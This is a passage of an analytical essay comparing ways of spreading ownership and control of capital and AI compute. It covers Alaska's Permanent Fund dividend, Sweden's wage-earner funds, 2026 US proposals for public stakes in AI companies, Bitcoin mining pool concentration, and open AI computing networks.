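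where the *Y*s are the fund's net income in each of the last five years and *R* is the number of eligible residents. Suppose the fund earns $2.5 billion every year and 640,000 people qualify. The formula takes 21% of $12.5 billion, which is $2.63 billion, and halves it. Each person gets about $2,050. Averaging over five years keeps one bad year on the stock market from wiping out the payment.

In 2016 the legislature approved a transfer of $1,362 million for dividends, in line with the formula. Governor Bill Walker, facing a large budget deficit after oil prices collapsed, used his veto to cut it to about $696 million. An override required the votes of three quarters of the legislators, who met in July but did not vote on one. Each Alaskan received $1,022, about half the formula amount. Walker said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends, according to the Associated Press (2017).

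State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the payment was automatic and the governor had nothing to veto. The state answered that the amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out.

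The court agreed with the state in August 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted the legislature and governor to keep control of spending. The court found that the 1976 amendment had not exempted the fund's income from that ban, so the dividend needs a new appropriation every year and the governor can cut it. Legislators had voted the money through every year since 1982, apparently to avoid a constitutional conflict, and for 34 years the payment had looked like a right.

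Alaskans then used their one control right, the vote, and in 2018 elected as governor Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay the full formula amount. The full dividend would have been about $3,000 in 2019, but the legislature settled on $1,606. It had also passed a law in 2018 that drew on the fund's earnings to pay for state services, so dividends now competed with schools and roads for the same money. The payment fell to $992 in 2020 and rose to $3,284 in 2022, when high oil prices allowed an extra sum for energy costs.

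British Telecom shares were more secure property than Alaska's dividend, because no minister could halve a shareholder's holding with a veto, as Alaska's governor could with the dividend. Many people who bought the shares later sold them, but Alaskans can't sell their future dividends, so the right to that income has stayed evenly spread for more than 40 years, though its value depends on each year's budget. A yearly allowance of computing time from state-owned data centers would be exposed to the same kind of cut.

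### What the dividend has done

Economists have used Alaska to study the effects of a government giving everyone money without conditions. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared employment in Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before dividends began in 1982. They found no fall in the share of people working, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people cut their hours while dividend spending created jobs in shops and services.

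Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, found in 2018 that the dividend had substantially reduced poverty among Indigenous families in rural Alaska, though the effect had shrunk over time. Using Anchorage police reports, Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer found that incidents involving drugs or alcohol rose 14% the day after the payment and 10% over the following four weeks, while property crime fell 8% and violent crime did not change. Over a whole year, the effects on crime were small.

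These studies are evidence against the fear that sharing out the returns on a public asset makes people stop working. But they cover payments of one or two thousand dollars a year, which is too little to live on, so they don't show what a much larger income would do.

Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, also hoped it would lead people who received a yearly payment to guard the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it. This has worked for the principal, which no later governor has been able to spend, but the dividend itself proved easier to cut.

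### Meidner's plan for Swedish companies

Sweden's wage-earner funds grew out of a problem with the unions' own pay policy. Unions wanted equal pay for the same kind of work at every company, so they held back wages at the most profitable ones, whose owners kept the difference. In 1971 the main trade union confederation set up a committee under its economist Rudolf Meidner to find a remedy that would not further concentrate wealth and power. The committee produced a first plan in 1975 and a final one in 1976.

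Meidner proposed that larger companies should issue new shares every year, worth a fifth of their profits, to funds under union control. The companies would keep the cash, and the existing shareholders would own a slightly smaller part of them each year. Take a company with 1,000 shares and a yearly profit equal to 10% of its value. A fifth of that profit is 2% of the company's value, so it issues 20 new shares, and the funds own 20 of 1,020. If this continues, the funds' part after *t* years is

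1 − 1/1.02^*t*,

which comes to 18% after ten years, a third after 20 and half after 35. At a company with twice the rate of profit, the funds would own half after about 18 years. No worker would hold any of these shares personally. Meidner wanted it that way, because individual workers might sell, and the shares would drift back to the wealthy.

The plan's defenders pointed out that a handful of unelected owners, above all the Wallenberg family, already dominated many of Sweden's largest companies, while union leaders at least answered to their members, who made up most of the workforce. Critics doubted that the plan would spread power. Assar Lindbeck, an economist and longtime Social Democrat, warned that the funds would concentrate economic power in union leaders and threaten a pluralist society, and he left the party over them. Union officials would also have negotiated pay both as the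 workers' representatives and as the companies' largest owners.

### The funds Sweden created and abolished

The Social Democrats returned to power in 1982 and passed a much weaker version in November 1983. Companies paid a 20% tax on profits above an exempt amount, and all employers paid slightly more toward pensions. The money went to five regional funds within the national pension system. These funds bought existing shares on the stock market instead of receiving newly issued ones. The government appointed nine members to each fund's board, and at least five had to represent employees. If a company's local unions asked, the fund had to give them half of the votes on its shares in that company.

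The law kept the funds small. No fund could buy shares that would take it to 8% of a listed company's votes, so all five together could not reach 40% even if they all bought shares in the same company. The funds were to receive no new money after 1990. Jonas Pontusson and Sarosh Kuruvilla, who studied the funds, argued that these limits made a lasting shift in ownership unlikely. A national audit found that the wage-earner funds and two other state pension funds together held only about 6% of the Stockholm exchange's value.

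Opponents still treated the funds as the first step toward socialism. Between 80,000 and 100,000 people marched against them on October 4, 1983, the largest demonstration the Swedish right had ever organized. The finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, also had doubts, and a photographer caught him at his desk in parliament writing a verse that mocked the funds.

The funds' returns did not make them popular either. The auditors found that the funds had earned about 5% less than a comparable share index since 1984, and that their value had grown about 20% less by 1991 than it would have in interest-bearing investments. Part of the second gap came from a general fall in share prices. The Stockholm market fell 30% in 1990 after inflation, and the five funds fell between 22% and 30%.

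A center-right government took office in 1991 and abolished the funds, which by then held around 20 billion kronor. Parliament put 6.5 billion into investment companies that backed smaller businesses, and planned to give the shares in these investment companies to the firms that had paid the profit tax. It allocated about 10 billion to research foundations and the remainder to a new state pension fund. The Social Democrats won again in 1994 but did not revive the funds, because leading members thought the argument over them had hurt the party.

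### Who held control in the three countries

| | Norway | Alaska | Sweden, 1984–1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who invests | Central bank | State corporation | Five boards, with a majority for employees |
| Who votes the shares | Central bank | State corporation and its managers | The boards, or local unions for half the votes |
| Who gets the income | Everyone, through the state budget | Each resident, and the state budget | National pension system |
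| Who can change the rules | Parliament | Legislature and governor; voters for the principal | Parliament |
| What became of it | Exclusions suspended in 2025 | Payment cut in 2016 | Abolished |

None of the three schemes gave citizens a vote in any company. Norway's fund has the broadest base of beneficiaries but perhaps the least control for its size, since its stakes are too small to direct a company and its managers mostly support company boards. Only Sweden's scheme was designed to shift control, which it moved from private owners to government-appointed boards and unions. The Swedish funds never grew large enough to show whether union members could have supervised their leaders well enough for this to count as spreading power.

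The Swedish case also shows how much the size of a fund's stakes matters politically. Swedish company owners had a great deal to lose from Meidner's plan and fought even the diluted version until it was abolished. Foreign companies have little reason to object to Norway's fund owning 1.5% of their shares, and the fund has survived every change of government. The exception was a foreign government's objection when the fund sold shares for ethical reasons.

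Unlike a one-time grant of chips, a fund's stake in a company does not shrink from year to year. But the citizens who owned the fund still could not run anything on the company's chips, and their income would depend on the government's budget, as it does in Alaska.

A government fund meant to restrain companies as well as share their profits would need much larger stakes than Norway allows its fund to hold. Officials would control the votes that came with those stakes and might use them for the government's own purposes. The government would also need profits from companies it regulates. American proposals for public stakes in AI companies face the same choice between smaller stakes that only share profits and larger ones that carry these risks.

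## American proposals for public stakes in AI companies

In 2026 American politicians and AI companies put forward several ways to give the public a share in AI's success, ranging from charitable gifts to public ownership of half the industry. Phil Trammell and Anson Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank such ideas by how much control citizens would get over capital, meaning the machines, buildings, chips and company shares that produce income. Both work at Epoch AI. From least control to most, their scale runs:

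- Philanthropic giving: the owners of capital hand over some of their income if they choose to.
- Universal basic income: the government pays everyone cash. Citizens influence the owners only by electing politicians who can tax and regulate them.
- A sovereign wealth fund, like Norway's or Alaska's: the state passes on the proceeds of its shares and can also vote them, even at a company that has moved abroad.
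- Universal basic capital: people own shares themselves, so they collect the dividends and cast the votes without the state in between.
- Universal basic capital with kill switches: people own particular pieces of equipment, each with a device that lets its owner redirect it, shut it down or even destroy it.

The order is approximate, as Trammell and Ho point out. A democratic state that used a large block of votes aggressively might give its citizens more influence than millions of separate shareholders would have, and shares can be non-voting. The scale also describes only what people hold initially. Britons who bought British Airways shares in 1987 started near the strong end, but about three quarters of the shareholdings had disappeared three years later.

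### Why citizens might want more than cash

Trammell and Ho consider a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to include robots that can do people's physical work. Most income might then go to the owners of capital, and governments could tax the owners and send everyone else a check. Some people fear that the checks would eventually stop. Democracy and the welfare state spread after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because industry needed workers who could read and lived close together, which also helped them organize. Workers who wanted political rights could stop production by going on strike. If robots did the work, strikes would no longer stop production, and the owners of the robots would have less reason to keep paying.

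Trammell and Ho think this may be too gloomy. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labor the market values little, especially the elderly, the disabled and the very poor. Rich people also hold one another to the rules, because each one's taxes help fund a legal system that punishes the others for cheating. Such an arrangement could last even if nobody's work had much value.

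The evidence for this reply comes from countries where most adults still work, and where workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. It shows that payments can continue after their recipients stop working, but continuing them after almost everyone has stopped would be harder. Alaska's dividend is a milder warning, since the governor halved it one year even though its recipients were voters.

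If people need capital for security, the government could give them cash to buy it, but Trammell and Ho give reasons for handing out capital directly: people may save too little, a large fund can invest and vote more cheaply than small owners, and concentrated capital may harm everyone. The last reason helps explain what happened to voucher holders in Russia and small shareholders in Britain. A person who sells a voting share keeps the whole price but bears only a tiny part of the harm if control becomes concentrated. Selling can make sense for each owner and still leave all of them worse off, so a government that hands out capital to spread control has to restrict sales or hold the shares itself.

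### Giving citizens an off-switch

Kill switches would give citizens physical control of hardware. If 10,000 people each owned one chip in the same building and 1,000 of them objected to how the operator was using the chips, they would lose a shareholder vote by nine to one. With switches, they could shut off a tenth of the chips without anyone else's agreement, much as strikers withdraw their labor. This could disrupt far more than a tenth of the computing work, because a training run needs thousands of chips working together.

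That also makes the idea dangerous. Trammell and Ho concede that it may sound "cartoonish" and that a badly designed version would carry immense risks for critical infrastructure. A thief or a foreign government that took over enough switches could shut down services that everyone depends on. People might also sell or rent out their switches, and the operator's staff, who have physical access to the machines, might find a way around the device. Trammell and Ho use the idea mainly to show how far control could go. None of the proposals for public stakes that politicians and companies made in 2026 goes nearly that far.

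### Sanders's plan to take half the stock

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. The bill would require every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI to pay a tax in stock. It covers AI data centers, the chips inside them, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, so it would reach hyperscalers and chip companies such as Nvidia as well as frontier labs. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it creates belongs to everyone. He wants stock because he considers it far more valuable than a share of the profits.

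Each company would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of them. A company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000, and the existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. If the company later issued ten shares to its employees, it would have to issue ten more to the Treasury. Without this rule, a company could shrink the public's stake by issuing new stock to others.

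The Treasury would also receive the same mix of share types that the other owners hold, so its share of the votes would match its share of the stock even at companies whose founders have special voting shares. Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder owns 100 special shares with ten votes each. The founder has half of the 2,000 votes. After the tax there would be 4,000 votes, of which the Treasury would have 2,000 and the founder 1,000, or a quarter.

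Half the votes is enough to block anything that needs a majority. In practice it would usually be enough to decide things too. If the other owners cast three quarters of their votes, as they typically do at large American companies, the fund would have

50 / (50 + 0.75 × 50) = 57%

of the votes cast. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, so Google's AI business could no longer belong to a company that also sells advertising.

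### Who would cast the fund's votes

Under the U.S. Senate bill, a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would cast all the votes attached to its shares and put as many representatives on company boards as those shares allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives could pursue these goals even against a company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. Citizens would have no shares to sell and no votes in the companies.

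The commission's independence depends mostly on how its members are chosen. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says candidates would come from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress". Under the bill, however, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats and the speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. For five of the seats, they would have to consult a committee's senior members from both parties. The president would choose from these lists, subject to Senate confirmation.

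When Sanders introduced the bill, Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, so Republican leaders would have written all seven lists. At most four members could belong to one party, but the other three could be independents who agreed with the president. All members would serve five-year terms that the bill does not stagger, so one president could fill every seat at about the same time.

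A president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This would protect good commissioners from political pressure, but it would also protect a president's allies from the next president. Commissioners could not hold AI stocks, come straight from an AI company, or take a job at one for five years after leaving. These rules would guard against capture by the companies much better than against capture by a governing party.

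A hostile government could use such a commission to replace a company's executives, block a merger that would help a rival of the president's friends, or press a developer to change how its models answer political questions, and it could describe each step as a public safety measure. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, but its representatives' actions in the boardroom would appear only in a yearly report that omitted companies' confidential information.

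Sanders answers that a handful of technology executives now make these decisions with no democratic input, whereas elected officials would choose the commissioners. That would make the commissioners more accountable than the executives, but it would not spread control among more people. John Coates worried about the power of roughly twelve people at fund managers. The Sanders bill would give seven commissioners the largest block of votes at every major AI company, and they would work for the same government that regulates those companies.

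### Whether the payments add up

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and that a 5% yearly payout would give everyone in the country more than $1,000. The payout figure follows from the fund estimate, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million people.

The source of the cash is much less clear. If half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, they would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is 5% of their combined value of $14 trillion, and few technology companies pay out anywhere near that much. If they paid 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person. Some of the best-known AI companies lose money. OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration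 Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*.

The commission could sell shares to make up the difference, though the bill does not require it to. Selling 5% of the fund's shares each year would cut its stake from 50% to

50% × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 30%

after ten years, whatever happened to the share price. The buyers would gain the votes that the public gave up. The commission could instead use its votes to make companies pay larger dividends, which would leave them less money for research and data centers. The fund can pay everyone $1,000 and keep its control only if AI companies become far more profitable than they are now.

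The $7 trillion figure also assumes that investors would pay as much for AI companies after the tax as before it. A 30% fall in prices would lower the payment to about $720. Sanders's office notes that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if values fell, since the government would have paid nothing for the stock. Households would still receive less, and much sooner after a crash than under Alaska's formula, which averages income over five years. The Sanders formula uses the fund's average value in a single year.

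Congress would also have to approve the money each year and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of checks, so the payments would be as easy to cut as Alaska's. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It went to committee the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed no further progress over the summer.

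### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In an April 2026 paper of policy ideas, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI (Thubron 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). Policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to provide its initial money. The fund would make long-term investments in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to people. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* gives the reasoning that if machines create a larger share of wealth, income will go mostly to those who "own the robots", so ownership has to spread.

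OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page introducing the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June 9 the company had received more than 400 responses and closed its inbox. It also offered people who would develop the ideas further grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested giving shares to President Trump's administration in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable, and in June 2026 he also discussed a sovereign wealth fund with Sanders. On June 5 Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become "a partner". Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported a public stake and preferred giving people assets in advance ("pre-distribution") to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware.

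The Financial Times reported in July that the talks concerned a 5% stake in OpenAI. That stake was worth nearly $43 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Altman wanted every large American AI developer to put the same percentage into a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. None of the others had agreed, and creating the fund would probably take an act of Congress.

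The sums are much smaller than in Sanders's proposal. A 5% stake in OpenAI alone is worth about $125 per American, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each person about $6. If all the companies in Sanders's $7 trillion estimate gave 5% of their stock, the fund would hold about $700 billion and could pay each person about $100 a year.

OpenAI's fund would also have little control. If it followed Alaska's model, a state body would vote the shares, and citizens would receive payments but could not sell their right to future ones. The votes would matter little at OpenAI, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company. A hostile president could do less with 5% of the votes than with half, though he might still sell the shares to a favored buyer or stop the payments. He could threaten the company with regulation whether or not the government owned shares.

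In October, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, still described the Public Wealth Fund as a proposal. The companies had not decided how such plans would work, how open they would be or who would choose the beneficiaries.

### Stakes the government already holds

The US government had already become a shareholder in several companies without creating a fund. SAN describes three of the deals:

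| Company | What the government got | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Intel (chips) | Nearly 10% of the common stock, for $8.9 billion | May buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its factories |
| MP Materials (rare earths) | An effective 15%, for $400 million | May buy more shares at a fixed price for ten years |
| U.S. Steel | A "golden share", with no part of the equity | May veto plant closures and other major decisions |

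Intel makes chips, so this stake comes closest to public ownership in the compute supply chain. Its terms resemble those of Norway's fund more than Sanders's bill. The government became Intel's largest shareholder but took no board seats, and Thubron describes the stake as passive. At U.S. Steel, the government owns nothing that pays a dividend, yet it has the strongest control of the three. The Russian state would also have had control without dividends at the truck maker ZIL if Yeltsin had granted its director's request.

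Ordinary Americans have no claim on the government's stakes. They cannot sell them, officials use any powers that come with them, and the income goes to the government with no particular use set in advance, according to Fortune (2026). Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the government has taken or sought a stake during Trump's second term. The government had completed 15 of the deals and part of another four, and the other 22 had only been announced. Cato, a libertarian think tank, opposes the deals and says the administration built the portfolio one deal at a time after learning that a proper sovereign wealth fund would need action by Congress. The Senate's defense bill for 2027 would let the Pentagon keep buying stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries until 2037.

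### What the companies have promised on their own

Philanthropic giving is at the weak end of Trammell and Ho's scale, and two large companies took steps toward it in October 2026. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, so 5% would be worth about $75 billion.

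The fund would be a company that Anthropic wholly owns. It might give to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, but citizens would have no claim on it and no stake they could sell. American company law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, so the fund's Anthropic shares would probably carry no votes while it held them. Boston 25 News reports that a fund of this type does not have to pay out 5% of its assets each year, as a private foundation must, and can disclose less. Neither a hostile government nor the public would have a seat from which to direct the fund.

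Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that companies give shares directly to the public, then promised one SpaceX share to every child in America in 2027. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) put the gift at $10.7 billion, or $146 for each of 73 million children. Musk gave no details, so it is unclear who would vote the shares or when families could sell them. Of all these offers, only Musk's would make individuals shareholders, and if families could sell freely, many would probably do so, as the buyers of British Gas shares did.

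Trammell and Ho know of no one who proposes relying on charity for long-term security. The wealthy could make yearly gifts a condition of cooperating with one another, but they could renegotiate that condition among themselves, and the recipients would have no way to object.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that all these stakes would make the government an owner of companies it regulates. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would get a contract if the Pentagon owned stock in one supplier and a rival offered a better price, according to Cato. A government that owned part of OpenAI would face the same conflict of interest whenever it bought AI services or considered a rule that would cost OpenAI money. Supporters reply that if AI companies become some of the most valuable businesses in history, taxpayers should get more than promises.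 That is a good reason to collect money from the companies, but a tax on profits would do so without giving the government shares to protect. Only people who also want the public to have shareholder votes need to accept the conflict of interest.

The public might also come to depend on AI profits. Futurism's *Market Intelligence* objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry, and that the government could instead expand programs such as unemployment insurance. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* adds that a government with shares in AI companies would have a reason to rescue them with public money, as it rescued banks and carmakers in 2008. The Sanders bill forbids using its fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for them with other money.

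This pressure would depend on the size of the payments. Sanders's $350 billion would equal about a twentieth of federal spending, a much smaller share than Norway's government draws from its fund. A 5% public stake would produce perhaps a tenth as much as Sanders's plan, and few politicians would relax a safety rule to protect that amount, though they might if voters had come to expect a check every year.

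Some critics think AI companies want public stakes as protection against regulation. The Decoder suggests that a stake would give OpenAI political cover before it goes public, and Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects AI companies of seeking insurance against both regulation and Chinese competition. A 5% stake would not legally prevent any regulation, but Norway's stakes of little more than 1% in the largest technology companies gave its politicians a reason to relax their own ethical rules.

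The American Action Forum, the policy institute that Holtz-Eakin leads, makes a more specific objection to Sanders's bill. American law generally forbids one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, because that makes it easy for them to stop competing. The commission would have representatives at every large AI company, all with the same five goals. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rival companies, but a court would probably struggle to tell coordination from several boards following the same instructions. The commission could weaken competition much more directly than the index funds that own shares in rival airlines because, unlike them, it would choose directors and give them common goals.

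Other critics told The Center Square that a 50% tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill tries to prevent such moves by treating a company that moves its headquarters as American if its old shareholders still own more than half of it, or if it is still managed mainly from the United States and does substantial business there. This rule would cover a company that changed only its legal address, but not a new company that founders started abroad to avoid giving up half of it.

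### What Americans tell pollsters

In a July 2026 survey, 69% of Americans supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Polls reported by The National also showed general unease about AI, with 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll saying the technology was developing too fast and about 73% of voters in a Quinnipiac poll opposing data centers in their own communities.

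Support of 69% is high for a plan that would take half of some of the country's largest companies, but that figure measures support for the transfer of stock. Voters might feel differently about the commission once they learned which party's leaders would draw up the lists of candidates. In Sweden, much of the fight over Meidner's plan was about who would control the shares.

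## Bitcoin mining and other open computing networks

In an open computing network, anyone can connect a machine, keep physical control of it, and earn money for the work it does. A public stake in an AI company, by contrast, would leave the company in control of its chips. Bitcoin, a digital currency that has run without a central bank since 2009, is the largest open computing network. Although anyone can join, the operators of two mining pools now direct almost half of its computing power.

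### What miners do

Bitcoin records payments in a public ledger, the blockchain, one block at a time. Miners, the people and companies that run the network's computers, compete to add the next block. A miner combines recent payments with an arbitrary number and puts them through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a 256-bit number. *Hashpower allocation in Pay-per-Share blockchain mining pools* (2025) explains that the slightest change to the input gives an unrelated result. Miners therefore have to keep trying different numbers until one of them gets a result below a set target. That miner adds the block and collects new bitcoins and fees.

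Each try at mining a block has the same tiny chance of success, so a miner with twice the computing power makes twice as many tries and wins twice as often. The software adjusts the target about every two weeks to keep blocks roughly ten minutes apart, or 144 a day, however many machines take part. A miner who adds no machines while others do therefore wins less often over time, much as a fixed amount of AI compute becomes a smaller share of the world's growing stock.

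### Why miners join pools

A miner with one millionth of the network's power can expect one reward every

1,000,000 / 144 ≈ 6,944 days,

or 19 years. This is only an average. The chance of winning nothing in *t* years is about e^(−*t*/19), which is 59% after ten years and 35% after 20. The electricity bill comes every month, and the machine will wear out long before the reward is likely to arrive.

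A mining pool solves this problem. Members' machines work on blocks that the pool's operator prepares and send in their near misses, called shares, to prove how much work they have done. Suppose the pool has 30% of the network's power, so it wins about 43 blocks a day. The small miner supplies one part in 300,000 of the pool's power and gets that fraction of each reward. At 3.125 bitcoins a block, this comes to 0.00045 bitcoin a day, the same average the miner would have earned alone. The pool pays this amount daily, minus a fee.

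Larger pools can offer miners steadier income. A pool's daily block count typically varies by about the square root of its average. A pool with 30% of the network averages 43 blocks a day, give or take seven, while a pool with 1% wins between none and three on most days. Many operators pay a fixed amount per share whether or not the pool wins a block, and a small operator needs much larger reserves relative to its size to do this. Foundry, which operates the largest pool, does no mining itself and offers mining companies a predictable cash flow, according to Fortune's *Bitcoin mining giant Foundry adds new pool for privacy focused Zcash* (2026).

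Pool members keep their machines and nearly all of their income, but they give up a control right, because the operator normally decides which payments go into the block. Most have a sensible private reason for doing so, as did the savers who chose cheap index funds.

### How concentrated the pools became

An operator with more than half of the Bitcoin network's computing power could outpace everyone else, refuse payments and reverse recent ones. The risk begins below half, since a pool with 40% has about a 50% chance of outpacing all the others for six blocks, according to b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025).

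In January 2014, GHash.io, a pool owned by CEX.io, went from 32% to 42% of Bitcoin's mining power in a day, according to SiliconANGLE (2014). Miners urged one another to leave, and CEX.io said it had a plan to stay below 51%. In mid-June the pool nevertheless reached 55% for about 24 hours, according to Hacking Distributed's *How a Mining Monopoly Can Attack Bitcoin* (2014). BitFury, a large mining company, moved some of its machines out that month because of the outcry. By mid-July GHash.io had fallen to 33% and promised to stay below 39.99%, according to Finance Magnates' *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit*.

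The largest pools have increased their share since then. The first three rows below come from b10c, and the last from Hashrate Index's *Top Bitcoin Mining Pools*.

| Date | Two largest pools | Six largest pools |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Under 30% | Under 65% |
| 2019–2022 | About 35% | About 75% |
| December 2023 | Over 55% | 90% |
| About October 2026 | 48% | 85% |

In the latest figures, which cover one week of blocks, Foundry had 26.6%, AntPool 21.0%, F2Pool 16.4% and ViaBTC 9.8%. Over a period that short, chance alone can change a large pool's share by one or two percentage points.

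These figures probably understate the concentration. Several smaller pools have sent their members blocks almost identical to AntPool's, and b10c infers that they pass on AntPool's work under their own names. If so, AntPool and its partners directed about 40% of the network in 2023 and early 2024, and six operators produced 96% to 99% of all blocks. The latest table still lists SecPool, one of the suspected partners, separately with 4%.

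Control is also concentrated in the supply of machines. Miners use chips that compute only Bitcoin's hash function, and ordinary computers can't realistically compete with them. Bitmain, the dominant maker of these machines, owns AntPool, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*. A miner who leaves AntPool will probably still buy the next machine from Bitmain.

The price of electricity also matters, because two miners with the same machine win equally often but can pay different amounts to run it. Coin Insider's *Mining Pools Controlling 75% of Bitcoin Hashrate Join Stratum V2 Working Group* reports that up to a fifth of miners were operating at a loss, and those with expensive power are the first to stop. The United States had 37.5% of the network's computing power in early 2026 and Russia had 16.4% (Philpot, 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*). Home miners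 supply a negligible share.

### When the freedom to leave has restrained pools

Defenders of pools reply that operators do not own the machines. A miner can switch a machine to another pool within minutes, far more easily than a Czech investor could leave a voucher fund. Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* compares a pool operator to the leader of a coalition, who has power only while the members stay. But it adds that a pool abusing its position could use some of the proceeds to pay members to stay.

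The 2014 episode gives the reply some support. Everyone could see that GHash.io had passed half of the network's computing power, and the price of bitcoin fell by as much as 11% in 12 hours, which hurt miners. But warnings in January had not kept the pool from passing that threshold five months later. Calls to leave the pool worked only once the danger was obvious and large miners responded.

Miners have reacted much less to the concentration since 2023. Foundry has kept roughly 30% of hash rate for most of that time, and no single pool has openly passed half. Members of a suspected partner pool may not know that AntPool prepares their blocks. Each miner also bears only a tiny part of the harm from concentration, like a shareholder who sells a vote.

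Miners who leave one large pool often join another. Earlier in 2026 Foundry had a 31.6% share and AntPool 15.3%, according to Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*. By about October Foundry had lost five percentage points and AntPool had gained nearly six, so their combined share barely changed. Competition between pools can keep fees low while control stays concentrated.

Stratum V2 is a technical remedy that would let pool members choose the payments in their own blocks while still sharing income. Pools would keep their shares of computing power, but their operators would lose much of the control those shares give them. Pools with about 75% of the network's power have joined the group developing Stratum V2, though joining does not mean they use it. According to Bitcoin Magazine, in 2026 the mining company GoMining became the first to choose the payments for its own block on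 DMND, a small pool that runs the system. OCEAN, another pool that lets members build their own blocks, has 1% or 2% of the network's power.

### Open networks for AI computing

David and Daniil Liberman want to do for AI what Bitcoin did for money. In *We watched social media concentrate* (2026), they argue that an open network doesn't need to outperform the hyperscalers, because a usable alternative would limit what the largest companies can demand. Their network, Gonka, pays people who contribute chips for running AI models. It had 10,729 H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to Coinlive. Google had more than 400 times as many.

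Paying strangers for AI work is harder than paying them to solve Bitcoin's puzzles. Anyone can check a winning hash with one calculation, but checking that someone else's computer ran the right model can take nearly as much computing as running the model again. Pearl, a blockchain whose mining software came out in May 2026, was supposed to secure its payments and do AI work at the same time. Its miners multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of the computing in AI models.

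Pearl's mining network grew to the equivalent of about 320,000 graphics chips but did no useful AI work, according to Basu (2026) in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*. Most were consumer cards, and at this task they matched perhaps 40,000 H100s. The software checks that the multiplication is correct but not that the numbers come from an AI model, so miners can multiply random numbers. Doing real AI work would reduce their output by an estimated 10% to 30%. Basu wrote a program that used only random numbers, and a mining pool with 21% of the network accepted 44 of its results.

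Basu also searched the most popular mining program for text associated with AI software and found none. This evidence is weaker, since developers can remove such text, but the program's low memory use also suggests it was not running a model. Rents for cheap graphics chips rose 38% after the program's release, compared with 15% for data center chips. Basu attributes the 23-point difference to Pearl, so an open network meant to make AI computing more available apparently made it more expensive.

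### Training a model on scattered machines

Chips in a data center exchange results constantly over fast links. At a typical home upload speed, the usual methods would take about 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while, then send the other sites a compressed summary of what changed.

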